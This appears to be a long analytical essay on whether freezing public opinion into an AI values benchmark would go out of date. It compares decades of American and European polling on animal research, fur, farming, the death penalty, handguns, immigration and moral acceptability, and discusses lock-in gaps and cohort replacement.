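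The 2004 poll contained a hint of what was coming. Only 47% of adults under 30 accepted medical testing, compared with 65% of those aged 30 or over. Suppose that nobody changed their mind after 2004, and that everyone who has since reached adulthood answers as the under-30s did that year. People who were 30 or over in 2004 now make up roughly 45% of adults, so acceptance in 2026 would be

0.45 × 65% + 0.55 × 47% ≈ 55%

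On these assumptions, cohort replacement explains seven points of the 17-point fall. The other ten must come from people who changed their minds or from new adults who are even more likely to object than young people were in 2004. The estimate is rough, since a poll of 1,000 people includes perhaps 200 under 30.

Unlike on climate change, Republicans and Democrats have moved closer together on medical testing on animals. Republicans used to be much more likely to accept it, but Gallup found in 2025 that their acceptance had fallen towards the Democrats' lower level. The difference was eight points in 2026.

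In 2004, 63% of poll respondents accepted fur, compared with 57% in 2026. That six-point drop is barely outside the margin of error, and the 2025 figure was 61%. Acceptance was 54% in 2008 and 53% in 2019, which Church & Culture's *Gallup's Annual Morality Poll* reports as the low. Freezing values in 2004 would have locked in a figure six points above the 2026 level, and freezing them in 2019 would have locked in one four points below it.

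Age would have been a poor guide to how attitudes to fur would change. In December 1993, 57% of adults under 30 opposed wearing it, compared with 50% of all adults, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Creatures Great and--Equal?* (1993). Animal activists told the newspaper that children were their best hope of changing the country. In 2025, however, young adults were the age group most accepting of fur.

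### The scattered record from around 1990

Gallup's list began in 2001, so a designer in 1990 would have had to find separate polls. Herzog and Dorr, in *Electronically Available Surveys of Attitudes Toward Animals*, later searched an archive of nearly 300,000 American survey questions going back to the 1930s. They found 13 questions under "animal welfare", 56 under "animal rights" and 135 under "cat", seven of which were about CAT scans.

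Some of the evidence was also hard to get. The American Medical Association regularly paid Gallup to ask about animal research in the 1980s and 1990s. When Herzog telephoned to ask for recent results, a spokesperson told him, wrongly, that the association had never commissioned such surveys.

The polls that do survive disagree widely. Herzog, Rowan and Kossow (2001), in *Social attitudes and animals*, reviewed fifty years of them, and Faunalytics' *State of the Animals 2001* lists many of the figures. In 1948, 85% of Americans favoured using live animals in medical teaching and research. A designer in 1990 who wanted an updated figure could have chosen among these:

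| What the pollster asked about | Year | In favour | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research on animals if it were the only way to cure AIDS | 1989 | 78% | 15% |
| Using animals in biomedical research | 1989 | 64% | 29% |
| Research that causes pain and injury to animals like dogs and chimpanzees | 1990 | 50% | 44% |

The last row comes from a series for the National Science Foundation, the American government's science funder, and Faunalytics' *Public Attitude Of Dogs And Chimpanzees In Research* gives the question's full wording. Support in that series was 53% in 1988 and 50% in 1995, so a freeze in 1990 would have stayed accurate for at least five years. Nobody seems to have asked Americans any of the three questions recently, so the lock-in gap to 2026 is unknown. If the 64% in the middle row measured roughly what Gallup later measured, most of the decline came after 2001, but the questions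 were worded differently.

In 1989 pollsters asked whether it was sometimes "perfectly okay" to kill an animal for its fur or whether it was wrong, and 46% said it was wrong. *Public Is Heeding Animal-Rights Activists* (Associated Press, 1996) reports that 59% said so in November 1995, when a new poll used exactly the same wording. But in 2001 Gallup found about six in ten in favour of fur, when extending the earlier trend would have predicted almost universal disapproval. Opinion may have swung back, but the wording probably matters more. Gallup asked about "buying and wearing" fur, which respondents could consider without thinking about the killing.

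In a 1991 survey, 56% of respondents said hunting animals as a sport was morally wrong. A year earlier, only 21% had supported the goal of "a total ban on all types of hunting" in a survey by the National Shooting Sports Foundation, which promotes hunting. Gallup found nearly the same support for a total ban over a decade later, at 22% in 2003 and 21% in 2008. So Americans could think sport hunting wrong without wanting to outlaw hunting for food or to control deer. A chatbot would have sounded like an opponent or a defender of hunting depending on whether it worked from the moral or the legal answer.

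There is less evidence of public attitudes to farming than to animal research, hunting or fur, although farms and slaughterhouses kill far more animals than the other three combined. In 1989 the Animal Industry Foundation, a livestock group, asked people whether farmers treated various animals humanely. For pigs, 63% said yes and 13% said no; for laying hens, 56% said yes and 19% said no. In 1995 another pollster described how some of these animals lived, and 91% of respondents disapproved of keeping pigs for life in stalls too narrow to turn around in, while 90% disapproved of cages too small for a hen to stretch its wings.

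Farmers were already using these stalls and cages at the time of the 1989 poll. Many people who thought then that pigs lived decently had probably never heard how most breeding sows spent their lives. As with smoking, a freeze would have preserved a factual belief along with a value, and here the two supported opposite conclusions about pig farming. A system given the 1989 answers would have reassured its users about pig farming, but the same people's reaction to a description of the stalls suggests that they would have wanted a different answer. The 1995 question did not mention the price of pork, though, and mentioning it might have softened some answers.

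### The same rights as people

Gallup asked in 2003 whether animals deserve "the exact same rights as people to be free from harm and exploitation", some protection, or little protection because they are "just animals". A quarter of respondents chose the same rights. *In U.S., More Say Animals Should Have Same Rights as People* (Riffkin, 2015) reports that the share was still 25% in 2008 and rose to 32% in 2015. Only 497 people answered the question in 2015, so the seven-point rise is just beyond the margin of error of about six points.

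Probably not all of these people meant it literally. In *Public Lukewarm on Animal Rights*, Moore (2003) reports that 44% of them opposed a ban on medical research on laboratory animals, and 55% opposed a ban on all hunting. Nearly a quarter even opposed strict laws on the treatment of farm animals. Moore suggests that the question about rights made people think of pets, while "laboratory animals" made them think of mice and rats.

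A similar principle had far more support in the 1995 Associated Press poll, where two-thirds agreed that freedom from suffering should matter as much for animals as for people. People readily agree with a single appealing statement, but Gallup's respondents had to choose between the principle and a moderate alternative, and 71% chose the alternative in 2003.

### What the two freezes would have stored

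| Freeze date | View | Survey used | Share | Last comparable reading | Lock-in gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | Using animals in biomedical research is right | 1989 | 64% | None since the 1990s | Unknown |
| 1990 | Killing an animal for its fur is wrong | 1989 | 46% | 59% (1995) | +13 points |
| 1990 | Farmers treat pigs humanely | 1989 | 63% | None | Unknown |
| 2005 | Medical testing on animals is acceptable | Gallup, May 2004 | 62% | 45% (2026) | −17 points |
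| 2005 | Wearing fur is acceptable | Gallup, May 2004 | 63% | 57% (2026) | −6 points |
| 2005 | Animals deserve the same rights as people | Gallup, May 2003 | 25% | 32% (2015) | +7 points |
| 2005 | Strict laws should govern the treatment of farm animals | Gallup, May 2003 | 62% | 64% (2008) | +2 points |

A 2005 freeze would have locked in approval of animal testing and fur, but also support for stricter laws on the treatment of farm animals. The 1990 results are much less certain, and a longer search might not help, because nobody can now poll the public of 1990. Even in 2026, Gallup's list of moral issues has only three questions about animals, on medical testing, fur and cloning, and none about eating or farming them.

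Academic surveys fill little of this gap. In *Changes in attitudes toward animals in the United States* (2016), George, Slagle and colleagues repeated questions from a 1978 survey about how much people liked 26 species. Average scores in the two surveys were almost perfectly correlated (r = 0.95), though Americans had come to like wolves, coyotes, sharks and bats considerably more. The researchers think these increases could reflect growing concern for animal welfare. But their list included no pigs, cattle or chickens, and people who like an animal may still be willing to eat it.

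### Voting and eating

When Americans have voted on how farmers confine animals, the results have matched what they told pollsters. California's Proposition 2 required that laying hens, breeding pigs and veal calves have enough room to turn around and extend their limbs. About 63% of voters approved it in November 2008, six months after 64% of Americans told Gallup they supported strict laws on farm animals. In 2018 about 63% of California's voters approved stricter rules, which also covered eggs, pork and veal from other states. Massachusetts passed a similar measure in 2016 with about 78% of the vote.

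Campaigners choose states where they expect to win, so these are not random samples of the country. Laws elsewhere differ. Park and Valentino (2019) note in *Animals are People Too* that Arizona bans the metal crates that hold breeding sows, while Kansas permits them.

Voters have been much less willing to end a use of animals altogether. In November 2024, about 64% of Denver voters rejected a ban on slaughterhouses, which would have closed a single lamb plant, and about 58% rejected a ban on selling fur. In Sonoma County, California, about 85% voted against a ban on large livestock farms. In 2022, about 63% of Swiss voters rejected a proposal to end factory farming.

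Some surveys had suggested that such bans were achievable. In 2017 the Sentience Institute, a think tank that studies moral concern for animals, found that 49% of American adults supported a ban on factory farming and 47% a ban on slaughterhouses. Agricultural economists at Oklahoma State University doubted these findings, but they repeated the slaughterhouse question and got nearly the same result. When they then asked the supporters whether they had known that they would not be able to eat meat without slaughterhouses, about three-quarters said yes.

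That answer isn't strong evidence that they meant it, since few people like to admit that they missed something so obvious. The original survey also asked people to agree or disagree with statements, a format that tends to inflate agreement. When the research group Rethink Priorities later asked the question in a more balanced way, only a small minority backed a ban. Denver's result lies between the two, but the city is more liberal than the country as a whole. A benchmark that stored the 47% would have counted nearly half the public as supporting a policy that many of them would probably vote against.

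People's diets differ most from their stated attitudes. In the 1995 poll in which two-thirds rated animals' freedom from suffering as important as people's, 71% said they frequently ate meat, poultry or fish and 2% said they never did. The label "vegetarian" is also unreliable, since a magazine survey cited by the Los Angeles Times in 1993 found 12 million self-described vegetarians, about three times as many people as that 2% represents. The Week's *One-third of Americans think animals should have the same rights as people* compares the 32% who held that view in 2015 with the 5% who called themselves vegetarian in a 2012 Gallup poll. The vegetarian figure was 4% in Gallup's 2023 poll.

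Between 1975 and the mid-1990s, Americans' consumption of red meat fell from 126 to 115 pounds per person, while their consumption of poultry doubled. A chicken yields far less meat than a cow, so this change in diet increased the number of animals killed. The Associated Press put the total at more than 6.5 billion a year at the time, and American slaughterhouses now kill over nine billion chickens alone each year.

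Someone can sensibly vote for a cage-free law and still buy cheaper eggs until it passes, without being a hypocrite. A shopper who buys cage-free eggs pays more and helps very few hens, while a law affects millions of hens and makes every shopper pay. Others may believe that they already act on their values. In the Sentience Institute's survey, 75% said they usually bought products from humanely treated animals, although the institute estimates that about 99% of American farm animals live on factory farms.

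A designer must therefore decide whether "public values" means what people say or what they do. In both 1990 and 2005, a benchmark built on purchases would have shown almost complete indifference to farm animals, while one built on polls would have shown broad concern. The ballot results are perhaps the best compromise, because voters know the outcome will bind them. But California had held no such vote by 2005, so neither freeze could have used its results.

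### European opinion

European opinion on animal research was more divided than American opinion in the early 1990s. Pifer, Shimizu and Pifer (1994), in *Public attitudes toward animal research*, compared 15 countries and found more opposition among women than men in every one. According to Faunalytics' *Public Attitudes Toward Animal Research*, 68% of French respondents were opposed, the highest share. In the Netherlands, 32% of men and 58% of women were opposed. Freezing French values at that time would have locked in a clear majority against animal research, while most American polls showed a majority in favor.

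In a survey from the late 1990s, British respondents' approval of animal experiments depended on the purpose and on whether the animals felt pain. To develop a leukaemia drug for children, 75% approved of experiments on monkeys if the monkeys felt no pain, and 52% approved if they did. For testing a cosmetic ingredient, approval was 30% without pain and 6% with it. A benchmark with one figure for "animal research" would omit these distinctions, which an AI system advising a laboratory would need.

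Eurobarometer, the European Union's polling series, found in 2015 that 82% of EU citizens thought farm animals should have better protection than they had. In 2023 the figure was 84%. The two figures are close, but the question asks people to compare their wishes with current law, so freezing the answer would mean continuing to call for more protection however much the law improved.

### Those whom no pollster asks

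These surveys record what people think about animals but not the animals' own interests, which a benchmark affects if an AI system uses it to advise farmers, shoppers or legislators. A larger sample would have let Gallup's 1958 poll reliably measure what Black Americans thought about interracial marriage, but animals cannot answer a survey of any size.

In a benchmark, an animal's interests therefore count only as far as people care about it and know how it lives. People are more concerned about animals they are fond of. In a 1983 survey, 89% expressed concern about dogs, 70% about farm animals and 34% about hamsters, guinea pigs and mice. Support for using animals in research is lower for the animals people care about more, at 51% for dogs and 76% for rats and mice. These figures do not depend on how much a mouse or a dog can suffer.

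Many respondents already consider animals' interests, as the 90% disapproval of the cages shows. A developer could also ask animal scientists what hens need and add their findings to the survey answers. But somebody would still have to decide how much a hen's needs should count against the price of eggs, which is the judgment the developer turned to the public for.

Pollsters don't interview children or people not yet born either. Most of them will eventually be old enough to answer a survey, so a benchmark that the developer keeps updating will come to include them. It will never include animals, only later and perhaps better-informed human opinions about them. A freeze in 1990 would have excluded even those opinions and locked in the view of the 63% who thought that farmers treated pigs humanely.

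## 1960 to 2026: attitudes that stayed put or reversed

Opinion on adultery has hardly changed in the past 25 years. Gallup found that 7% of Americans considered affairs by married people morally acceptable in 2001 and 8% did in 2025. Interracial marriage, smoking and same-sex marriage are famous cases because opinion on them changed a great deal, so anyone who tests a values freeze only on them will overestimate how quickly the frozen values go out of date.

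### How choosing examples inflates the cost

Suppose that a snapshot holds 100 answers. Thirty years later, 60 of them are unchanged, 30 have moved by 10 points and 10 have moved by 40 points. Ignoring direction, the average lock-in gap is

(60 × 0 + 30 × 10 + 10 × 40) / 100 = 7 points

Selective examples can give a badly wrong impression of the whole snapshot even when every figure quoted is correct. A critic of the freeze who picks five examples from the ten attitudes that moved most will report an average gap of 40 points, while a defender who picks five from the 60 that stayed put will report a gap of zero.

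To find the typical gap, a tester has to choose survey questions without looking at how the answers changed. In *The Rational Public* (1992), Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro came close by counting how many repeated questions showed significant change. The study Rosenfeld cites, a count of this kind covering more than 1,000 questions, found average opinion stable on most of them. "Stable" has a limited meaning here, because sampling error hides small changes and opinion has little time to move when a pollster repeats a question after three years.

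### What people think has changed

The psychologists Adam Mastroianni and Jason Dana chose their questions differently. In Experimental History's *You're probably wrong about how things have changed*, his account of their 2022 paper, Mastroianni explains that they asked 150 people to name three topics on which American opinion had changed over the past 50 years. He then searched national surveys for questions on those topics that had been asked at least twice, ten or more years apart, in the same or very similar words, and found 51 he could use. Because people had named topics on which they believed opinion had changed, these questions probably show more change than a random selection would.

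Even so, people overestimated how much attitudes had changed. A representative sample of 943 adults each saw 20 of the questions and estimated how the public had answered in the earliest and latest years. The average estimate exaggerated the change on 57% of the questions, understated it on 20%, and had the wrong direction on another 20%, including questions where there had been no change. Participants were wrong more than half the time about whether a view had gone from minority to majority or the reverse, so a person who lists such reversals from memory will get many of them wrong.

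Participants underestimated some changes, though, most of all the fall in opposition to interracial marriage. In general, they thought the past was more conservative than it was. For example, they thought support for banning handguns had grown since 1987, but it had fallen.

Vartanova, Eriksson and Strimling (2025), in *The accuracy of gist*, dispute the conclusion that people have little idea how public opinion has changed. They reanalysed Mastroianni and Dana's data and two data sets from their own group, which covered 98 and 74 issues. In all three data sets, the public's average estimate of change correlated with the actual change at slightly above 0.7, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. Among participants who thought opinion on an issue had changed, 70% on average got the direction right.

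The two readings are compatible. Exaggerating every change by the same factor doesn't affect a correlation, so if everyone thought each change was twice its real size, the correlation would still be 1. The 70% is also less impressive than it sounds, because guessing would give 50% and the calculation leaves out people who wrongly answered that nothing had changed. People seem to know roughly which attitudes moved a lot and which moved little, but they are poor judges of where opinion started. A retrospective test depends on that starting point, so it needs the original polls.

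The exceptions Vartanova and colleagues found include guns and climate change, where people's beliefs about how opinion had changed differed from the polls in the kind of change as well as its size. They suggest that people know about mass shootings and a warming climate, and infer that opinion must have responded. They have not yet tested this explanation, and all three samples were American.

A way to predict which attitudes will change would be more useful to a designer. In 2019 Strimling, Eriksson and two colleagues linked the direction of opinion change to the kinds of moral argument available to each side. If that link is reliable, a designer could mark the entries in a snapshot where one side has more persuasive arguments available, and expect those to go out of date first. Any such theory would struggle to explain an attitude that rises for decades and then falls, unless the arguments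 changed too. Vartanova and colleagues, all three of whom also worked on the 2019 study, stress that perceiving past change is a different task from forecasting, which has proved very difficult.

### Four contrasting series

The table covers four attitudes that did not change the way attitudes to interracial marriage did. Most entries use the survey nearest to the freeze date. The 1990 entries for the death penalty and immigration use polls from 1988 and 1986, because the nearer polls, from 1991 and 1993, had not yet been taken in 1990. The 2005 entry for affairs uses Gallup's first reading, from 2001, because Gallup found little change in acceptance over the following years.

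| View | Freeze date | Survey used | Share then | Latest share | Lock-in gap | Verdict flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favours the death penalty for murder | 1960 | March 1960 | 53% | 49% (2026) | −4 points | No, but the majority has gone |
| Favours the death penalty for murder | 1990 | September 1988 | 79% | 49% (2026) | −30 points | No, but the majority has gone |
| Favours the death penalty for murder | 2005 | October 2005 | 64% | 49% (2026) | −15 points | No, but the majority has gone |
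| Wants a ban on handguns | 1960 | July 1959 | 60% | 20% (2024) | −40 points | Yes |
| Wants a ban on handguns | 1990 | September 1990 | 41% | 20% (2024) | −21 points | No |
| Wants a ban on handguns | 2005 | October 2005 | 35% | 20% (2024) | −15 points | No |
| Wants less immigration | 1960 | June 1965 | 33% | 29% (2026) | −4 points | No majority to flip |
| Wants less immigration | 1990 | June 1986 | 49% | 29% (2026) | −20 points | No majority to flip |
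| Wants less immigration | 2005 | June 2005 | 46% | 29% (2026) | −17 points | No majority to flip |
| Finds extramarital affairs acceptable | 2005 | May 2001 | 7% | 8% (2025) | +1 point | No |

### Extramarital affairs

A freeze in 2005 would have locked in near-universal disapproval of affairs, which still matches public opinion. Someone designing a freeze in 1960 or 1990 would have had to find another pollster's question, because Gallup's list had not yet begun.

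The stability is surprising because other attitudes to sex and marriage were changing at the same time. Gallup found that acceptance of divorce, sex between unmarried people and having a baby outside marriage all rose significantly after 2001, even allowing for some decline in the past few years. The review attributes these changes to a growing belief that individuals can decide such matters for themselves. If that is right, affairs are probably an exception because they usually involve deceiving someone who has not agreed to them.

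The replacement of older generations by younger ones is unlikely to make affairs more accepted soon. Young adults used to have views similar to everyone else's, but they are now the least accepting age group, although acceptance is very low at every age.

Other answers look stable only if certain years are compared. Gambling was acceptable to 63% of Americans in both 2001 and 2025, but to 71% in 2020 and 2022. By May 2026 the figure had fallen to 57%, a record low, according to Gallup. A tester who compared 2001 with 2025 would find no gap, but one who compared 2001 with 2026 would find a gap of −6 points.

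### The death penalty

In March 1960, Gallup found that 53% of Americans favoured the death penalty for murder and 36% opposed it. Gallup's October 2026 figures were 49% in favour and 45% opposed, as Angelus News' *Poll* reports. Of the three freezes, the 1960 one is the closest to present opinion, and the four-point difference in support is within sampling error.

Support for the death penalty was far from its 1960 level for most of the years between 1960 and 2026. It fell to 42% in 1966, the only time in the series when opponents outnumbered supporters. It then rose to 80% in 1994, 27 points above the 1960 figure, and has mostly fallen since. Someone comparing the two figures then would have concluded that the 1960 public was far too lenient by 1994 standards.

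Moving the freeze date by a few years would have changed which attitude to the death penalty it locked in. Support was 68% in 1953, 47% in 1957 and 53% in 1960, and in 1966 a narrow plurality was opposed. Gallup standardised the question in 1953, so changes in wording don't explain these swings.

A single survey also doesn't show a trend. In March 1972, 50% of Americans favoured the death penalty, almost the same share as in 2026, but support was rising then and is falling now. The direction of change seems to matter to people. In one of Mastroianni and Dana's experiments, participants imagined that half the public wanted to ban the death penalty. According to Experimental History, they thought Congress would be more justified in passing a ban if support for it had risen from 33% than if it had fallen from 67%, whatever their own position. A chatbot given only the level of support could not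 take the trend into account when advising a legislator.

The reasons people give for their views on the death penalty have changed less than their conclusions. Among opponents, 41% said in 1991 that it was wrong to take a life, and 40% said so in 2014. Among supporters, the share who said the punishment fits the crime or cited "an eye for an eye" fell from 50% to 35%, though this remained by far the most common reason. The share of all Americans who thought the death penalty deters murder fell from 62% in 1985 to 51% in 1991 and 32% in 2011, but support rose slightly between 1985 and 1991, from 72% to 76%. Many people evidently wanted executions for reasons that had little to do with deterrence, so updating the factual beliefs in a 1990 snapshot, as a designer might for smoking, would have done little to bring its values up to date.

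### How the interview changes the verdict

Pew Research Center finds much higher current support for the death penalty than Gallup does. In Pew's July 2026 survey, 66% were in favour (Oliphant and Cerda, 2026, *Most Americans Favor the Death Penalty for Those Convicted of Murder*). Pew interviews people mostly online, while Gallup's series uses the telephone.

Pew measured the effect of this difference in 2019 and 2020 by running telephone and online surveys at nearly the same time. In three comparisons, support was 9 to 13 points lower by telephone. In September 2019, 55% were in favour by telephone and 65% online. Opposition was also higher by telephone, at 40% compared with 34%, so people declining to take a side explain only part of the gap. Perhaps some people are reluctant to tell a stranger that they support the death penalty for murder.

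Subtracting 9 to 13 points from Pew's 66% gives 53% to 57%, which is still above Gallup's 49%. Sampling error, wording or events could explain the remaining gap. Angelus News notes that Gallup began interviewing on 1 October, the day after a failed execution in Tennessee. Gallup calls its result statistically similar to the 52% it found a year earlier.

Pew and Gallup disagree on the direction of recent change. Support rose six points in Pew's online surveys between April 2021 and July 2026, but fell five points in Gallup's polls between October 2021 and October 2026. A tester who compared Gallup's 64% from 2005 with Pew's 66% would report no change in two decades, although Oliphant and Cerda warn against this kind of comparison.

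The verdict on the death penalty also changes when the question offers an alternative. When Gallup asked people to choose between the death penalty and life imprisonment for murder, 55% chose the death penalty in 1986 and 36% did in 2019, when 60% preferred life imprisonment. A 1990 freeze would have produced a verdict flip on this question, with a gap of −19 points. Supporters of the death penalty still outnumber opponents on the standard question, which offers no alternative.

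The US Supreme Court has faced a similar problem when deciding whether a punishment is cruel and unusual, because it asks whether the punishment fits society's "evolving standards of decency". According to the Death Penalty Information Center's *Public Opinion*, the court has been reluctant to use polls because results vary so much with the pollster and the wording. It has looked instead at what state legislatures, juries, prosecutors and governors do. A designer could build a benchmark from such records, but they exist only for questions that reach a court or a legislature.

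### A ban on handguns

A freeze in 1960 would have locked in majority support for a handgun ban. In July 1959, 60% of Americans wanted a law against possessing pistols and revolvers, except by the police and other authorised people. By October 2024, support for a handgun ban had fallen to 20%, which Gallup describes as statistically tied with the record low of 19%.

According to Gallup (2024), interviewers asked in 1959 and 1965 whether there "should be" such a law, and in 1975 and 1979 whether there "should or should not be" one. People tend to agree with a one-sided question, so the 1959 figure may be somewhat too high. But support had already dropped to 49% in 1965 with the same wording, so at least part of the decline was real. The later switch from "pistols and revolvers" to "handguns" is unlikely to have caused the fall, since support was 31% in 1979 with the old words and 38% in 1980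 with the new ones.

The date of the freeze matters because a majority opposed a ban by 1975, so freezes in 1990 and 2005 would both have locked in that opposition. Most people still oppose a ban, but the 1990 and 2005 figures overstate current support for one by 21 and 15 points. The size of the gap also depends on the year of the later survey. Gallup found 27% in favour in 2023, which would have made the gap from 2005 only −8 points.

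In the same 2024 survey, 56% of Americans wanted stricter laws on firearm sales and 52% wanted to ban assault rifles, so the handgun result doesn't mean that they have turned against gun control in general. A system that had only the handgun question would have underestimated support for both measures.

The series also poses a problem for anyone who assumes that later opinion is better. Many people who are glad that the public's 1960 views on marriage were not locked in wish its view of handguns had prevailed. Others would see the decline in support for a ban as growing respect for individual rights. Whether the 40-point gap counts for or against the freeze depends on who is right about handguns.

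### Immigration levels

Gallup (2026) lists answers since 1965 on whether immigration should increase, decrease or stay at its present level, so the data start five years too late for a 1960 freeze. In 1965, 39% wanted the present level, 33% wanted less, 7% wanted more, and a fifth had no opinion. In June 2026, 35% wanted the present level, 29% wanted less and 31% wanted more. A snapshot from the 1960s would look very accurate on the share who wanted less, but it would have missed the growth in the share who wanted more.

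Between those dates, opinion moved a long way toward wanting less immigration and then came back. The share who wanted less reached 65% in 1993 and 1995. A designer in 1990 would have relied on a 1986 CBS/New York Times poll, in which 49% wanted less, and would have locked in a gap of −20 points. A freeze in 1993 would have produced a gap of −36 points. In 2005, 46% wanted less immigration in June and 51% did in December, so whether a freeze locked in a majority would have depended on the month. Only half the sample was asked the question in December, so chance could explain much of the difference.

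Recent movement has been faster still. In June 2024, 55% of Americans wanted less immigration, and two years later only 29% did. The same 2005 snapshot therefore gives opposite results depending on when someone tests it:

gap in 2024 = 55 − 46 = +9 points

gap in 2026 = 29 − 46 = −17 points

Someone comparing public attitudes toward immigration with those of 2005 would have found them more restrictive in 2024 but more welcoming in 2026. Gallup found that the share of Republicans who wanted less immigration fell from 88% in 2024 to 48% in 2026.

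So many people are unlikely to have changed their values in two years. People answer the question by comparing the level of immigration they want with the present level, and immigration policy became much stricter after President Trump returned to office in January 2025. Someone who thought immigration too high in 2024 could be content in 2026 without having changed their mind about the right number. The stricter policy may also explain why support for hiring significantly more border agents fell from 76% to 49%. Here, as with the question of whether the government does "too little" about climate change, a later reader can learn little from a frozen answer without a record of the policy at the time.

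Answers to a more general question have been steadier. In every survey since 2001, most Americans have called immigration a good thing for the country, with a low of 52% in 2002. The figure was 61% in 2005 and 73% in 2026. Even in 2024, when a majority wanted less immigration, 64% said it was a good thing. A designer who froze the answer to this question would have preserved a view that most Americans still hold, but it would not have helped a system advise a legislator on how many visas to issue.

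### How many entries flip

None of these studies reports what share of majority views reverse over 20 or 30 years, but Gallup's list of moral questions allows a rough estimate. Gallup describes public opinion in both 2001 and 2025 on 11 of the listed behaviours.

| Behaviour | Acceptable in 2001 | Acceptable in 2025 | Majority verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extramarital affairs | 7% | 8% | Same |
| Cloning humans | 7% | 8% | Same |
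| Polygamy | 7% | 21% | Same |
| Suicide | 13% | about 20% | Same |
| Cloning animals | a minority | a minority | Same |
| Gay or lesbian relations | 40% | 64% | Flipped |
| Stem-cell research | just over half | 63% | Same |
| Wearing fur | about 60% | about 60% | Same |
| Gambling | 63% | 63% | Same |
| The death penalty | 63% | 56% | Same |
| Medical testing on animals | almost two-thirds | just under half | Majority lost |

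Only the verdict on gay relations clearly flipped in those 24 years. Including the lost majority on animal testing makes two in 11, or 18%. To convert this to other periods, suppose that each verdict has the same chance of flipping every year and never flips back. If a share f has flipped after 24 years, the share that has flipped after t years is

1 − (1 − f)^(t/24)

With one flip in 11, this gives 8% after 20 years and 11% after 30. With two, it gives 15% and 22%. The assumption that verdicts never flip back favors neither side of the argument, and it is plainly false for some attitudes. The verdict on the death penalty came close to flipping back twice.

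With only 11 questions, the usual 95% interval around two reversals in 11 runs from about 5% to nearly half, even before allowing for how Gallup chose the list. Acceptance of divorce, unmarried sex and having a baby outside marriage also rose, according to the review, which doesn't give the 2001 levels. All three had majority acceptance by 2025, so if all three started below 50%, the count would be five in 14, or 36%. A reasonable guess is that between a tenth and a fifth of majority verdicts on moral questions like these reverse within 20 to 30 years, though the true share could be as high as a third.

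The count of more than 1,000 questions supports the same conclusion, since a verdict can flip only if opinion changes, and opinion on most of those questions was stable. It doesn't give an exact upper limit on the share of verdicts that flipped, because the questions were not all repeated 20 or 30 years apart.

Stored percentages go out of date more often than majority verdicts. Six of the 11 figures in the table moved by about seven points or more, but only one or two verdicts changed. Acceptance of polygamy tripled, but a large majority still opposed it. A designer could flag entries near 50% as more likely to flip, but that would have missed interracial marriage, where approval began at 4% and later became the majority view.

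An average over questions also gives every question equal weight. If the majority's answer reverses on one question in ten, and that question is whether a couple may marry, the reversal matters more to the couple than the nine answers that lasted.

### The questions pollsters don't ask

Pollsters mostly ask about matters on which people disagree. They have little reason to ask whether it is wrong to rob a neighbour or abandon a child, because 99% agreement would make a dull news story. Such views are still part of public values, and an AI system needs them more often than a view on cloning. If a snapshot included them, the share of entries that later reversed would probably be much lower than the estimate from Gallup's list.

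Pollsters also drop questions once an issue seems settled. Gallup's latest figures on interracial marriage and on whether gay relations should be legal both date from 2021, when large majorities approved. A researcher who starts from the questions that pollsters still ask will miss some of the largest changes, and opinion will look more stable than it was. Mastroianni and Dana partly avoided this problem by starting with topics that people remembered, but they still needed surveys at least ten years apart.

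These two omissions bias the estimate in opposite directions, and nobody knows which effect is larger. A better test would ask a new sample every question from one questionnaire from around 1990, including those that now seem quaint or offensive. The tester then couldn't choose which attitudes to compare. The results would still reflect what pollsters in 1990 thought worth asking, as would any snapshot from that year.

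## Whether a frozen standard would have stopped opinion from changing

In every case so far, opinion was free to move because nobody had actually frozen it. The lock-in gap shows how far a benchmark would have fallen behind, which is lag. Measuring entrenchment takes a different comparison:

entrenchment = share who would hold the view without the freeze − share who hold it with the freeze

Suppose 30% of people support something at the freeze date. Thirty years later, 50% support it, but 60% would have without the freeze. The lock-in gap is 20 points (50 minus 30) and the entrenchment is 10 points (60 minus 50). If the freeze had stopped all change, the gap would be zero and the benchmark would look perfectly accurate. After a real freeze, a small lock-in gap could therefore mean either that the benchmark captured lasting values or that it kept values from changing.

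### Changed minds and new generations

National opinion can change because people change their minds or because of cohort replacement. In 1989 the sociologist Glenn Firebaugh published a method for separating the two. The researcher takes many years of survey answers and fits a line that predicts each answer from the year of the survey and the respondent's year of birth. The total change then splits into two parts:

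changed minds = yearly change among people born in the same year × years elapsed

cohort replacement = difference in support per birth year × rise in the average birth year

Suppose support rises by one point a year among people born in the same year, and is 0.6 points higher for each later birth year. Over 20 years, the average birth year of adults rises by 15. People changing their minds would then add 20 points to support, and younger cohorts replacing older ones would add 9, a little under a third of the 29-point total.

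The actual split for same-sex marriage is similar. The sociologist Dawn Baunach attributed only about a third of the change in American views to cohort replacement. *Attitudinal Change, Cohort Replacement, and the Liberalization of Attitudes about Same-sex Relationships* (Kranjac and Wagmiller, 2021) reviews earlier studies in which changed minds also mattered more than cohort replacement, across groups defined by age, sex, education and religion.

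Older people changed their minds too. According to Pew figures in The Society Pages' *Same Sex Different Attitudes*, support for same-sex marriage among Americans born between 1928 and 1945 rose from 17% in 2003 to 31% in 2013. New members cannot explain the rise, since a generation's birth years are fixed, though deaths may have altered its make-up slightly. Danigelis, Hardy and Cutler (2007) studied a wider range of social and political attitudes between 1972 and 2004 and found significant change within cohorts aged 60 and over.

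Most attitudes seem to change differently. Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, used General Social Survey panels from 2006 to 2014, in which interviewers returned to the same people. They compared two models of how a person answers:

active updating: answer now = previous answer + new influences

settled dispositions: answer now = lasting baseline + temporary influences

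Interviewing the same people three times is enough to distinguish a lasting change of view from a temporary shift in their answers. Take people who support a policy in the first interview and oppose it in the second. If they have updated their views, most will still oppose it in the third. If they have a settled disposition and something temporary affected one of their answers, the first answer will predict the third as well as the second does.

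Across 183 questions about attitudes and behaviour, people's answers fitted settled dispositions better than lasting changes of mind. Most apparent changes were temporary or were measurement errors. Lasting changes were somewhat more common among younger people, and on high-profile issues and public behaviour such as going to church. A later analysis of more than 500 questions from the same survey found even stronger evidence for settled dispositions. Kranjac and Wagmiller call attitudes to gay people an important exception.

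Researchers still disagree about how rarely adults change. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) points out that longer-running panel studies have found changes after major life transitions. *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* suggests that studies disagree partly because researchers ask whether people change, when they should ask how much.

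### What an AI system's advice could affect

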